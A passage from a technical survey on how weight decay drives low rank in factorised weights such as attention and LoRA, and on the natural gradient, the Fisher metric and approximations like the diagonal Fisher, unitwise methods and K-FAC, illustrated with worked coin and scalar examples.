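The effect on model quality was small. It was measured by perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. When the other layers had a decay of 0.1, perplexity was 11.72 with no decay on attention, 11.67 with 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. A decay of 0.1 on attention gave lower perplexity than 0 or 0.25 at every setting for the other layers. Kobayashi and colleagues warn that low rank can damage language models, but in their runs moderate decay on attention helped slightly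 and only stronger decay hurt.

They also found that in Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the squared norms of matching rows of W_Q and W_K were mostly equal, and the penalty on the factors almost coincided with the nuclear norm of the product. This is good evidence that large models reach balance, though balanced factors can have any rank.

The fall in rank at λ = 0.1 largely disappeared when Han and colleagues repeated the measurement on a one-billion-parameter model, where the attention products stayed close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In their Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product held steady up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance. AdamW's decay per step is ηλ, so some of the disagreement between the two studies may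 come from the learning rate η, which peaked at 0.001 in the smaller study and was 0.0004 by default in the larger one.

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) compares a two-layer transformer trained without weight decay to one trained with λ = 0.8. Strong decay shrank the query and key matrices and aligned many of their rows, so the rows covered fewer distinct directions.

### What changes under AdamW

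These experiments used AdamW, but the equivalence of minima is a result about the L2 penalty. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) points out that it is not obvious what objective training minimises with decoupled decay. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) shows that if a run converges, it ends at a point satisfying the first-order conditions for minimising the unpenalised loss under the constraint that no parameter exceeds 1/λ in absolute value.

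A limit of this kind does not produce a lasso penalty. With λ = 0.5, u and v can each be as large as 2, so their product can be as large as 4, and both targets in the table can be reached without shrinkage. For an attention head with 64 entries per key and λ = 0.1, each entry of W_KᵀW_Q can be as large as 6,400.

Kobayashi and colleagues connect AdamW to the L2 result by showing that, if AdamW converges and the weights are much smaller than 1/λ, it stops where training with an L2 penalty of strength ελ would. Here ε is the small constant that Adam adds for stability. But their language model used ε = 10⁻⁸, so λ = 0.1 corresponds to an L2 strength of 10⁻⁹. A penalty that weak cannot plausibly account for the drop in rank they measured.

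Gradient noise is a better candidate. In training on small batches, the recent size of a gradient does not fall to zero, because the gradient varies from batch to batch. Suppose the slope L′(w) has noise of standard deviation σ, much larger than its average. Adam then divides the gradient for u, which is L′(w)v, by roughly σ|v|, and the factor v cancels. The data's pull no longer weakens with the other factor, as it did under gradient flow. Setting the average update to zero gives |L′(w)| = σλ|u| and |L′(w)| = σλ|v|, so the factors balance and

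|L′(w)| = σλ√|w|.

This is the slope of a penalty proportional to |w|^(3/2), which lies between lasso and ridge. With σλ = 0.5, the target 0.3 shrinks to 0.12 and the target 4 to 3.12. Small weights shrink by a larger fraction than large ones but do not reach zero. If singular values behave similarly, AdamW would concentrate them in fewer directions without making the matrix exactly low-rank. The exponent 3/2 is only a guide, because the calculation covers one scalar weight and the noise in a matrix's entries is more complicated.

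The factors still seem to become balanced under AdamW. In a small transformer trained on a memory task, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the factors approached balance faster with stronger decay, and that the gap between the penalty and the nuclear norm closed.

### Decaying LoRA's factors

In LoRA, the update to each chosen weight matrix is ΔW = BA, and decay acts on the narrow matrices A and B. Mandica and colleagues point out that this controls only an upper bound on the size of the update:

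‖BA‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The bound can be loose for two reasons. First, the factors can be unbalanced. If they are single numbers, B = 10 and A = 0.1, the update is 1 but the bound is 50.005, and most of the penalty comes from the imbalance. Second, even when the factors are balanced, the bound equals the update's nuclear norm rather than its Frobenius norm. If the Frobenius norm is 1, the nuclear norm is 1 for a rank-one update and about 2.83 for an update with eight equal singular values. Weight decay therefore favours an update concentrated in one direction over one with the same Frobenius norm spread equally across eight.

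*LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) states that, for LoRA, minimising the loss with an L2 penalty on the factors is equivalent to minimising it with a nuclear-norm penalty on the update, subject to LoRA's rank limit. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) uses the same equivalence for SGD with weight decay.

However, fine-tuning may be too short to reach balance. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A random, so the factors begin unbalanced. At the gradient-flow rate, weight decay with a learning rate of 0.0002 and λ = 0.1 would remove only about a third of this imbalance in 10,000 steps. Decay can still push towards low rank before balance is reached. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) reports that stronger decay lowered the ratio of nuclear to Frobenius norm when the early language model GPT-2 was fine-tuned with LoRA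 for 500 steps. This ratio is 1 for a rank-one matrix and rises as the singular values become more even.

Decoupled decay also shrinks a LoRA update about twice as fast as it would a full matrix at the same setting, because multiplying both factors by (1 − ηλ) multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)². *LoRA-Muon* (2026) corrects this by multiplying each factor by √(1 − ηλ), which is meant to let settings tuned on full matrices carry over to LoRA.

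Another option is to penalise the product directly. *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers* (2021) calls this Frobenius decay and tests it on image classifiers whose layers are products of two matrices. Under ordinary decay, the penalty on the factors matched the nuclear norm of the product throughout training. Frobenius decay gave better models, even though it was the stronger penalty. In networks whose shape already limits the rank, the nuclear norm's additional pull towards low rank may be undesirable.

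### Applying the nuclear norm on purpose

Low rank is useful for compression because two factors of rank r store r(m + n) numbers, instead of the mn in a full m × n matrix. For a square matrix of width 1,280, this saves memory when r is below 640. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) therefore applies the nuclear norm to unfactorised weight matrices.

Ordinary decay multiplies every singular value by 1 − ηλ. Spectral weight decay first takes the optimiser's step and then subtracts ηλ from every singular value. If ηλ = 0.0001, a singular value of 1 loses 0.01% of its size and one of 0.001 loses 10%. Computing singular values at every step would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates the subtraction with a few matrix multiplications. A singular value smaller than ηλ can overshoot zero under this rule, whereas an exact nuclear-norm step would stop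 at zero. In a test on a 124-million-parameter model, the exact step reached a similar rank but ended with a higher loss.

Andriianov and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models of 124, 257 and 500 million parameters. They measured effective rank, a count of singular values that gives little weight to small ones. Compared with no decay, weight decay of λ = 0.7 cut the average effective rank in the 257-million-parameter model by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%.

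They then compressed the trained models, allowing validation loss to rise up to 4% above that of the best uncompressed model of the same size. At 500 million parameters, the model trained with spectral decay could be compressed 1.89-fold, compared with 1.14-fold for standard decay. Speed increased less, by a factor of 1.18 with spectral decay and 1.01 with standard decay, and the factorised models were faster only with large batches.

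The pull towards low rank also made the network memorise fewer wrong labels. With 60% of the training labels replaced at random, a network classifying handwritten digits reached 63.6% accuracy on clean test images under spectral decay and 45.8% under ordinary decay. Each run had a fixed length, with no clean data for deciding when to stop, so the networks had time to memorise errors.

With the nuclear norm, the penalty still depends on parameterisation because spectral decay acts on the query and key matrices separately, so the argument from the start of this section applies again. For scalar factors, λ(|u| + |v|) is at least 2λ√|w|, which has the same shape as the four-factor penalty in the table. Spectral decay therefore pulls the query-key product towards low rank more sharply than it pulls a single matrix.

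The effect of spectral decay also depends on when it is applied and on the optimiser. Applying it for 1,000 steps to an already trained 124-million-parameter model lowered the effective rank by only 15.9% and raised the loss by 2.46%. During pretraining, Adam gave a favourable trade-off between rank and loss, but with Muon, which evens out the singular values of each update, the loss rose steeply as the rank fell. Reaching an effective rank of about 300 took λ = 0.8 with Adam and 0.4 with Muon, so the strength of even a penalty defined on singular values depends on the optimiser.

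## The Fisher metric and the natural gradient

Adam and Muon set the scale of each step from the gradient with respect to the weights, so reparameterising a layer changes the training path. The natural gradient instead sets the scale from the model's predictions. Amari (1998) argued in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* that when a parameter space has an underlying structure, the natural gradient gives the steepest direction and the ordinary gradient does not. For a model that predicts probabilities, the Fisher matrix defines that structure.

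### Measuring a change by its effect on predictions

Suppose a network gives each possible label y a probability p_θ(y) for some input. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction moves when the parameters change by d:

KL = E[log p_θ(y) − log p_θ₊d(y)],

where E is the average over labels that the model itself generates with parameters θ. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are the same and positive otherwise. It contains only probabilities, so it has the same value in any coordinates.

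For a small d, expanding the second logarithm to second order gives

KL ≈ −dᵀE[∇log p] − ½dᵀE[∇²log p]d,

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. The first term vanishes because probabilities sum to one:

E[∇log p] = Σ p(∇p/p) = ∇Σp = 0.

In the second term, ∇²log p equals ∇²p/p − (∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ, and the average of ∇²p/p is zero for the same reason. That leaves

KL ≈ ½dᵀFd, with F = E[(∇log p)(∇log p)ᵀ].

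F is the Fisher matrix. For a whole network, F is also an average over the training inputs.

For a coin with probability p of heads, the derivative of the log-probability is 1/p for heads and −1/(1 − p) for tails. Averaging the squares of these derivatives, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, gives F = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). This is 4 for a fair coin and 11.1 at p = 0.9. Raising p by 0.01 therefore produces a KL divergence between the old and new predictions of about 0.0002 at p = 0.5 and 0.0006 at p = 0.9.

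### The steepest step

Among all small changes d with the same KL, the steepest one lowers the loss most. To find it, minimise dᵀ∇L subject to ½dᵀFd = c. At the minimum, the gradients of the objective and the constraint are parallel, so ∇L = −μFd for some positive number μ, and

d = −(1/μ)F⁻¹∇L.

The direction F⁻¹∇L is the natural gradient. Amari's *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* states the same result for any metric G, with G⁻¹ in place of F⁻¹. If G = I, the steepest direction is the ordinary gradient.

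Holding the KL fixed would require a new μ at every step. People usually choose a learning rate η instead and update

θ ← θ − ηF⁻¹∇L.

The KL of a step is then about ½η²∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L, which falls as the gradient shrinks.

### Why the path does not depend on the coordinates

Let ψ = φ(θ) be a reparameterisation with Jacobian J. By the chain rule, ∇_ψ log p = J⁻ᵀ∇_θ log p. Substituting this into the definition of the Fisher matrix gives

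F_ψ = J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹,

which is the transformation rule for a metric.

Suppose training takes infinitesimally small steps, so that dθ/dt = −F⁻¹∇_θL. Someone who trains the same model in ψ follows

dψ/dt = −F_ψ⁻¹∇_ψL = −(JF⁻¹Jᵀ)(J⁻ᵀ∇_θL) = −JF⁻¹∇_θL = J dθ/dt.

The last expression is the velocity of the θ path, converted to ψ. If the two runs start from the same function, they pass through the same functions at the same times.

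Plain gradient descent generally fails this test, as the earlier example of a tenfold stretch showed. It passes for every loss only if JᵀJ = I, which is true of rotations and reflections.

### One step with a coin

Real training takes finite steps. For example, suppose a coin model starts at p = 0.9 and trains with η = 0.1 on data in which half the flips are heads. The slope of the loss is (p − 0.5)/(p(1 − p)) = 4.44 in p and p − 0.5 = 0.4 in the log-odds z. The Fisher matrix is 11.1 in p and p(1 − p) = 0.09 in z.

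In p, gradient descent subtracts 0.444 and the natural gradient subtracts 0.1 × 4.44/11.1 = 0.04. In z, which starts at 2.197, gradient descent subtracts 0.04 and the natural gradient subtracts 0.1 × 0.4/0.09 = 0.444. Converting the results back to probabilities gives:

| Method | Step taken in p | Step taken in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.456 | 0.896 |
| Natural gradient | 0.860 | 0.852 |

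In p, gradient descent jumps past the best value of 0.5, while in log-odds it barely moves. A smaller learning rate would not make the two runs match, because gradient descent initially changes p about 123 times as fast when run in p as when run in log-odds. With several parameters, the runs would also move in different directions.

The natural gradient initially changes p at the same rate in both coordinates. Its exact path is p = 0.5 + 0.4e^(−t), which reaches 0.862 at t = 0.1. A finite step leaves this path because it continues in a straight line at the initial speed. A straight line in log-odds is a curve in p, so the two steps end 0.008 apart.

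The gap shrinks as the steps get shorter. Ten steps with η = 0.01 lead to 0.8618 when taken in p and 0.8612 when taken in log-odds. With η = 1, a single step lands exactly on 0.5 in p but overshoots to 0.096 in log-odds. Song, Song and Ermon (2018) report in *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* that practitioners usually set the natural gradient's learning rate near 1.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, bounds the difference between one natural-gradient step taken in two coordinate systems by the error of a linear approximation to the map between them. The bound grows with the square of the step length and with the curvature of the map. If the map is affine (linear plus a constant), finite steps agree exactly.

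Song and colleagues reduce the discrepancy by following the path more closely. One of their methods takes half a step, recomputes the gradient and the Fisher matrix there, and uses them for the full step. For the coin with η = 0.1, this gives p = 0.862 when the step is taken in p and p = 0.863 when it is taken in log-odds, but it requires a second gradient and a second matrix inversion. Another method bends the step towards a geodesic, the shortest path under the Fisher metric. An exact geodesic step would give p = 0.857 in either coordinate. Geodesics are too hard to compute for most models, so they approximate them, and a faster variant needs only one inversion per step. Their corrected updates trained networks faster than the ordinary natural gradient.

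### The empirical Fisher

The average in the Fisher matrix runs over labels that the model generates. Much published code uses the labels in the training data instead, which produces the empirical Fisher:

F̃ = (1/N) Σᵢ (∇log p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ))(∇log p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ))ᵀ.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) point out in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that the name "empirical Fisher" is misleading, because an empirical estimate of F would use labels drawn from the model, not the training labels. Statisticians use the same name for the matrix that combines observed inputs with labels from the model, which machine-learning papers call the Fisher.

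For the coin at p = 0.9, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the log-odds is 0.1 for heads and −0.9 for tails. The Fisher matrix averages the squared derivatives using the model's probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and equals 0.09. The empirical Fisher averages them using the data frequencies, 0.5 and 0.5, and equals 0.41. Replacing the Fisher matrix with the empirical Fisher therefore makes the step 4.6 times shorter. The step is also 4.6 times shorter in p, because both matrices transform the same way under a change of parameter. An update can therefore be invariant to parameterisation even when it uses the wrong matrix.

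If the model's p matched the data frequency, the two matrices would be equal. Kunstner and colleagues say that for the matrices to agree near the minimum of the loss, some parameter setting must reproduce the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data to find it. Good accuracy is not evidence that the first condition holds. In their logistic regression examples, the models that violated it classified at least 85% of points correctly, while the one that satisfied it classified 73%.

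Large networks tend to fail the second condition, because they can fit their training labels almost perfectly. In regression with squared error, each example's contribution to F̃ is proportional to its squared error, so F̃ shrinks towards zero as the fit improves, while F does not. Martens illustrates this with a one-parameter model whose loss is ½θ², for which F = 1 and F̃ = θ². From θ = 0.1 with η = 0.1, a natural-gradient step moves θ to 0.09, whereas a step using F̃ divides the gradient of 0.1 by 0.01 and moves θ to −0.9.

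The errors can affect an update's direction as well as its length. On a regression task with Boston housing data, Kunstner and colleagues found that the empirical and true Fisher matrices sometimes gave nearly opposite updates. Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, trained a small network to compress and reproduce 16 random strings of 100 bits. With the true Fisher matrix, restricted to a separate block for each unit, the final loss was between 0.3 and 1.5 bits per string. Replacing the model's labels with the training targets when calculating the matrix raised the loss to between 25 and 28 bits per string.

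Kunstner and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that methods related to the empirical Fisher work well because they adapt to gradient noise. The empirical Fisher is, up to scale, the average outer product of single-example gradients, so it is large in directions where those gradients vary widely, and dividing by it shortens noisy steps. The best-known of these methods is Adam, which keeps a running average of squared gradients. Adam divides by the square root of this average, which avoids the runaway steps of the one-parameter example but takes it further from the natural gradient. The noise explanation fits how Adam behaves. Kunstner and colleagues see little reason to use the empirical Fisher as a stand-in for F, because sampling one label from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same order of computation.

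### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The Gauss-Newton matrix comes from approximating the curvature of the loss. Let Dᵢ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs for input xᵢ with respect to the parameters, and Hᵢ the second derivatives of that example's loss with respect to the outputs. The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix is

G = (1/N) Σᵢ DᵢᵀHᵢDᵢ.

The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and drops the curvature of the outputs as functions of the parameters. The Fisher matrix has the same form, but with the Fisher matrix of the output distribution in place of Hᵢ, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs on example i.

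The two are therefore equal whenever those inner matrices are. Martens shows that this happens if the loss is a negative log-probability and the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. In such a family, the log-probability is linear in the natural parameters apart from a normalising term that doesn't involve the label, so the second derivatives are the same for every label. Squared error with a fixed variance qualifies, and so does the usual classification loss if the outputs are logits, the scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities.

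The Gauss-Newton matrix G depends on which quantity one treats as the model's output. For the coin, treating the log-odds as the output gives G = 0.09 in log-odds, the same as F. Treating p as the output gives G = 50.6 in p, where F is 11.1 and the empirical Fisher is also 50.6. Kunstner and colleagues note that the empirical Fisher always fits the formal definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if one takes the probability of the observed label as the output. They argue that this choice discards the useful curvature, because the part it ignores doesn't vanish as the fit improves.

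The Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives, does not transform as a metric under nonlinear changes of coordinates, because these add a term that depends on the gradient. For the coin, the Hessian is 50.6 in p and 0.09 in log-odds, whereas a metric of 50.6 in p would be 0.41 in log-odds. Newton's method, which preconditions with the Hessian, is therefore invariant to linear changes of coordinates but not in general to nonlinear ones.

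Martens uses the link with the Gauss-Newton matrix to explain why natural-gradient steps might make good progress. Steepest descent in KL divergence explains the direction of an infinitesimal step, but it gives no obvious reason for a finite step to lower the loss more than an ordinary gradient step would. If the Fisher matrix F approximates the curvature of the loss, then −F⁻¹∇L is roughly the step to the minimum of a local quadratic model, and a learning rate near 1 makes sense.

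### What singles out the Fisher metric

Kristiadi and colleagues' argument that any properly transformed metric gives invariance applies here too. In *Lecture 3*, Grosse (2022) describes a general method for constructing a metric by choosing a way to measure distance between outputs, then measuring a parameter change by how far it moves the outputs. This gives a metric in any parameter coordinates. Using the KL divergence gives the Fisher matrix, and using squared distance between outputs gives another metric. Grosse says there is "nothing that special about" the Fisher metric for neural networks.

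People have built other metrics for particular purposes. Bai, Rosenberg and Xu (2022), in *A Geometric Understanding of Natural Gradient*, compare functions by their derivatives as well as their values because the loss depends on the function only at the training inputs. Under a metric that compares only values, the gradient of the loss in the space of all functions would be a sum of infinitely narrow spikes, which is not an ordinary function. Their early experiments with the resulting method were promising. Amari used a metric based on matrix multiplication to separate mixed signals, such as several voices recorded together. The resulting natural gradient was much simpler to compute than the ordinary gradient and worked better.

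Yet Amari also states that the Fisher metric is the only invariant metric for probability distributions. This seems to conflict with Grosse because "invariant" has two meanings. Grosse considers changes to the parameters, whereas the uniqueness result, Chentsov's theorem, is about changes to the description of the data.

Suppose that every time a coin lands heads, someone rolls a fair die and records whether the result is odd or even. There are now three outcomes, with probabilities p/2, p/2 and 1 − p. The die says nothing about the coin, so merging the two kinds of heads loses no information about p. Statisticians call such a lossless summary a sufficient statistic. A reasonable metric should give the same length to a change dp before and after merging. The Fisher metric adds up (change in probability)²/probability over the outcomes, so with three outcomes it gives

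2 × (dp/2)²/(p/2) + dp²/(1 − p) = dp²/p + dp²/(1 − p),

which is the two-outcome value. The plain sum of squared changes in probability fails, since it is 1.5dp² with three outcomes and 2dp² with two.

Chentsov's theorem states that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only Riemannian metric on statistical models that is invariant under sufficient statistics. The exact conditions differ between versions of the theorem. Dowty (2017), in *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families*, compares the original with later versions by Ay and colleagues and by Bauer and colleagues, and proves a new version for exponential families.

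| Version | Models on which the metric must be defined | Changes that must preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All models with finitely many possible outcomes | All sufficient statistics |
| Ay and colleagues | All models on a given smooth space of outcomes | All sufficient statistics, including discontinuous ones |
| Bauer and colleagues | All smooth positive densities on a compact space of two or more dimensions | All smooth invertible maps of that space to itself |
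| Dowty | One exponential family and the families derived from it | Its standard sufficient statistics, and repeated independent sampling up to a factor n |

Dowty's version also needs a mild continuity condition. The factor n means that the squared length is n times as large for n independent observations as for one. Dowty points out that the versions by Ay and by Bauer don't rule out another natural metric on a single model, one that doesn't extend to the much larger collections of models those versions cover.

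For a classifier with a finite set of labels and inputs, the original conditions are easy to state, and they give a reason to prefer the Fisher metric if only probabilities matter. They don't determine which inputs to average over. They also rule out metrics that depend on what the labels mean, such as one that treats shifting probability from "cat" to "lynx" as a smaller change than shifting it from "cat" to "lorry".

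Chentsov's theorem also implies nothing about how fast a network trains. Amari argues that natural-gradient learning is fast because, seeing each example once, it eventually becomes as accurate as the best estimator that can use all the examples together. The proof assumes that a network of the same form generated the data, and uses a learning rate that falls as 1/t. Martens shows that on convex quadratic losses, plain SGD with a constant learning rate reaches the same long-run convergence speed if one averages its parameters over time. In that case, any advantage of the natural gradient lies in how quickly it escapes a poor starting point. That may matter a great deal in a run of limited length, but it depends on F approximating curvature.

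### More parameters than the data determine

So far we have assumed that F is invertible, but for a large network it may not be. F averages one term per training input, and each term's rank is at most that of the output distribution's Fisher matrix. For a classifier with ten classes, that rank is nine because the probabilities must sum to one, so with 50,000 training images the rank of F is at most 450,000. If the network has ten million parameters, F assigns zero length to at least 9.55 million linearly independent directions, so F is singular.

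One remedy is the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, F⁺. If F and the gradient come from the same examples, many different steps would each produce the desired change in predictions, and F⁺∇L gives the one with the smallest Euclidean length. The choice of step therefore depends on the Euclidean metric again.

Let f(x) = abx, so that the effective weight is w = ab, and suppose the loss is ½(w − 5)² and the inputs have mean square 1. At a = 2 and b = 3, w is 6 and

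F = [[9, 6], [6, 4]],

which has determinant zero. It gives no length to the direction (2, −3), along which w does not change to first order. With η = 0.1, the pseudoinverse step changes a by −0.023 and b by −0.015, and w by about −0.1. Now use 10a as the coordinate in place of a. The step changes a by −0.0007 and b by −0.049, and w again by about −0.1.

van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, prove the general result. The direction in which the model moves is invariant under smooth invertible reparameterisation, even if F is singular. The parameter step that produces it is not. They argue that only the movement of the model matters, since that determines performance. This is right for training on the data loss alone. But weight decay on a and b depends on a² + b² as well as on w, so the choice of step matters again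 once a penalty acts on the parameters.

Their theorem compares coordinates for the same set of parameters, so it doesn't make training the factors a and b equivalent to training the single weight w = ab. At a = b = 0, changing either factor alone leaves w at zero, so F and the gradient with respect to a and b are both zero and training cannot start. Training w directly doesn't have this problem.

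The other remedy, damping, replaces F with F + δI, where δ > 0. For the product example with δ = 1, w changes by 93% of the undamped amount in the coordinates (a, b) and by 80% in (10a, b). Damping therefore affects how the model moves as well as which parameters are chosen. For the coin at p = 0.9, damping with δ = 0.1 leaves 99% of the natural gradient's speed when the parameter is p and 47% when it is the log-odds, however small η is. As δ grows, the update approaches ∇L/δ, which is gradient descent in the programmer's coordinates.

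Damping makes the matrix invertible, and it also limits the step when F is non-singular but has tiny eigenvalues. Without damping, F⁻¹ can produce huge steps in the corresponding directions, where the quadratic model is accurate only nearby. Reducing η shortens the step in every direction, whereas damping mostly shortens it where F is small. Martens reports that damped Gauss-Newton steps with a learning rate of 1 made much more progress than undamped steps of the best possible length. Damping may therefore be worth some loss of invariance.

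Ollivier's string-copying experiment shows roughly how large that loss is. Switching the network's activation function from the sigmoid to tanh is equivalent to dividing the connection weights by four and shifting the biases. This change is linear, so undamped natural-gradient steps would have exactly the same effect with either function. With ordinary gradient descent, the final loss was about 36 bits per string with the sigmoid and 25 with tanh. With the damped Fisher-based methods, matched runs drifted apart after about a dozen iterations, but overall performance was the same with either function.

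## Approximations of the Fisher matrix and the invariances they keep

The Fisher matrix of a network with ten million parameters has a hundred trillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Practical methods keep a small part of the matrix, and discarding the rest can make the step depend on the coordinates again. An approximation C gives the update −ηC⁻¹∇L. Under a linear change of coordinates ψ = Jθ, this update takes the same step in both coordinate systems if C becomes J⁻ᵀCJ⁻¹, because the factors of J then cancel as they did for F. Each approximation satisfies this condition for only some matrices J.

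### One number per parameter

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of F and discards every interaction between parameters. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss in θᵢ, the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηgᵢ/Fᵢᵢ, with Fᵢᵢ = E[(∂log p/∂θᵢ)²].

Adam also stores one scale per parameter. It keeps a running average mᵢ of the gradient and another, vᵢ, of its square, and updates

θᵢ ← θᵢ − ηmᵢ/(√vᵢ + ε).

Rescaling one coordinate shows what the square root does. Let ψ₁ = 10θ₁, and suppose that in θ₁ the slope is 5 and both F₁₁ and v₁ are 25. In ψ₁ the slope is 0.5 and the squares are 0.25. Ignoring ε, each method subtracts the following amounts:

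| Method | From θ₁ | From ψ₁ | The ψ₁ step, converted to θ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 5η | 0.5η | 0.05η |
| Diagonal Fisher | 0.2η | 2η | 0.2η |
| Adam | η | η | 0.1η |

The diagonal Fisher compensates exactly, because dividing by the squared slope makes the step in ψ₁ ten times larger, as it should be, whereas Adam divides by the square root of the averaged squared slope and leaves the step the same size. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier (2016), in *Practical Riemannian Neural Networks*, explain this with physical units. A gradient has the inverse of the parameter's unit, so gradient descent needs a learning rate in the parameter's unit squared. Dividing by the gradient's recent size, as Adam does, leaves a learning rate in the parameter's unit. This is why Adam's learning rate needs a smaller correction than SGD's after a switch to the NTK convention.

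*SANIA* (2023) proves that removing the square root from AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam that sums squared gradients instead of averaging them, makes it invariant to rescaling. *Remove that Square Root* (2024) shows the same for a related method on generalised linear models. Dividing by squared gradients without taking the root also means that multiplying the loss by 100 makes the step 100 times smaller, whereas Adam's step stays the same.

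The square root can be traced to a choice of penalty. *A Tale of Two Geometries* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of optimisers whose preconditioner minimises a formula. For a single parameter with mean squared gradient v and preconditioner h, the formula is v/h + h, which is smallest at h = √v. The penalty term h depends on the parameter's units. If log h replaces it, the minimum is at h = v, and rescaling the parameter only adds a constant to the formula.

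Rescaling a network's input features is equivalent to rescaling its first-layer weights, so the effect is easy to test. In *Preconditioned Norms*, Veprikov, Bolatov and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on Mushrooms, a standard classification data set, and on a copy with each input feature multiplied by its own random factor. AdamW and Muon ended with higher training loss and lower test accuracy on the rescaled data. For two methods without the square root, the curves for the original and rescaled data overlapped.

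### One block per unit

A diagonal matrix cannot compensate for changes that mix parameters, and even exchanging zeros and ones in the data does this. The exchange replaces each input x by 1 − x. A unit then computes the same output if its weights change sign and its bias increases by the sum of the old weights, so the new bias depends on all the old weights. Ollivier trained a network without hidden layers to reproduce a 50-bit string in which 75% of the bits were ones, and gradient descent learned this string faster than the same string with zeros and ones exchanged.

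Ollivier's unitwise natural gradient keeps a full block of the Fisher matrix for each unit and discards interactions between units. Let a be the vector of signals entering a unit, with a constant 1 added for the bias, and let g be the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the unit's weighted sum. The gradient for the unit's parameters w is then ga, so the block and the update are

F_unit = E[g²aaᵀ] and w ← w − ηF_unit⁻¹∇L.

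Replacing a with Pa, for any invertible matrix P, changes the block to PF_unitPᵀ and leaves the step unchanged. A unit that receives two nearly identical signals, f and f + 0.01h, therefore learns to use h as fast as a unit that receives f and h separately. The method does not compensate for changes that mix the weights of different units.

The quasi-diagonal version keeps less of each block, namely the diagonal and the row that links the bias to the weights. With index 0 for the bias, it computes

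dᵢ = (F₀₀gᵢ − F₀ᵢg₀)/(F₀₀Fᵢᵢ − F₀ᵢ²) for each weight, and

d₀ = (g₀ − Σᵢ F₀ᵢdᵢ)/F₀₀ for the bias,

where g₀ and gᵢ are now the slopes of the loss in the bias and in weight i. It then subtracts ηd. The sum in the second formula corrects the bias for the weight changes. If an input is on 75% of the time, raising its weight by 0.1 raises the unit's average weighted sum by 0.075, and the correction lowers the bias by about that much. Shifting or rescaling any incoming signal leaves the step unchanged, because the terms introduced by the shift cancel in both formulas. Mixing the signals with one another does change the step.

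These few extra terms made a large difference in Ollivier's string-copying task. The quasi-diagonal methods ended with a loss of 1.5 to 3.5 bits per string. Without the bias terms, one of them ended at about 12 bits with the sigmoid and 3.5 with tanh. Ollivier suggests that tanh did better because it kept the units' average activity near zero, where the correction matters least. Marceau-Caron and Ollivier start the running average of the matrix from the first batch of data, because starting it from the identity breaks the invariance at the beginning of training.

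### One Kronecker product per layer

K-FAC covers all the weights of a layer at once. Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, derive it from the form of a layer's gradient. The layer computes s = Wa from its inputs a, again with a constant 1 added. If g is the vector of derivatives of the log-probability with respect to s, the derivative with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ]. K-FAC replaces this average of a product by a product of averages:

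E[gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ] ≈ E[gᵢgₖ]E[aⱼaₗ].

In matrix form, the layer's block becomes A ⊗ B, where A = E[aaᵀ] describes the inputs and B = E[ggᵀ] the output gradients. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, a large matrix made of one copy of B for each entry of A, multiplied by that entry. Its inverse is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so the method never has to form the large matrix. If M is the gradient of the loss arranged in the shape of W, the update is

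W ← W − ηB⁻¹MA⁻¹.

K-FAC's approximation discards any link between the size of a layer's inputs and the size of its output gradients. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input a and output gradient g take the values (1, 1) and (3, 3) with equal probability. The true Fisher entry is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, while K-FAC uses 5 × 5 = 25. If the values are instead (1, 3) and (3, 1), the true entry is 9, but K-FAC still uses 25. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that probably never becomes exact in realistic conditions, though it reproduced the coarse pattern of the Fisher matrix in a small digit classifier. The simpler version of K-FAC also omits interactions between layers, while another version keeps those between neighbouring layers.

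To see which changes K-FAC compensates for, let the layer receive Pa instead of a and return Qs instead of s, for any invertible matrices P and Q. The weights become QWP⁻¹. The factors become PAPᵀ and Q⁻ᵀBQ⁻¹, and the gradient becomes Q⁻ᵀMPᵀ. Substituting these into the update gives

(QB⁻¹Qᵀ)(Q⁻ᵀMPᵀ)(P⁻ᵀA⁻¹P⁻¹) = Q(B⁻¹MA⁻¹)P⁻¹,

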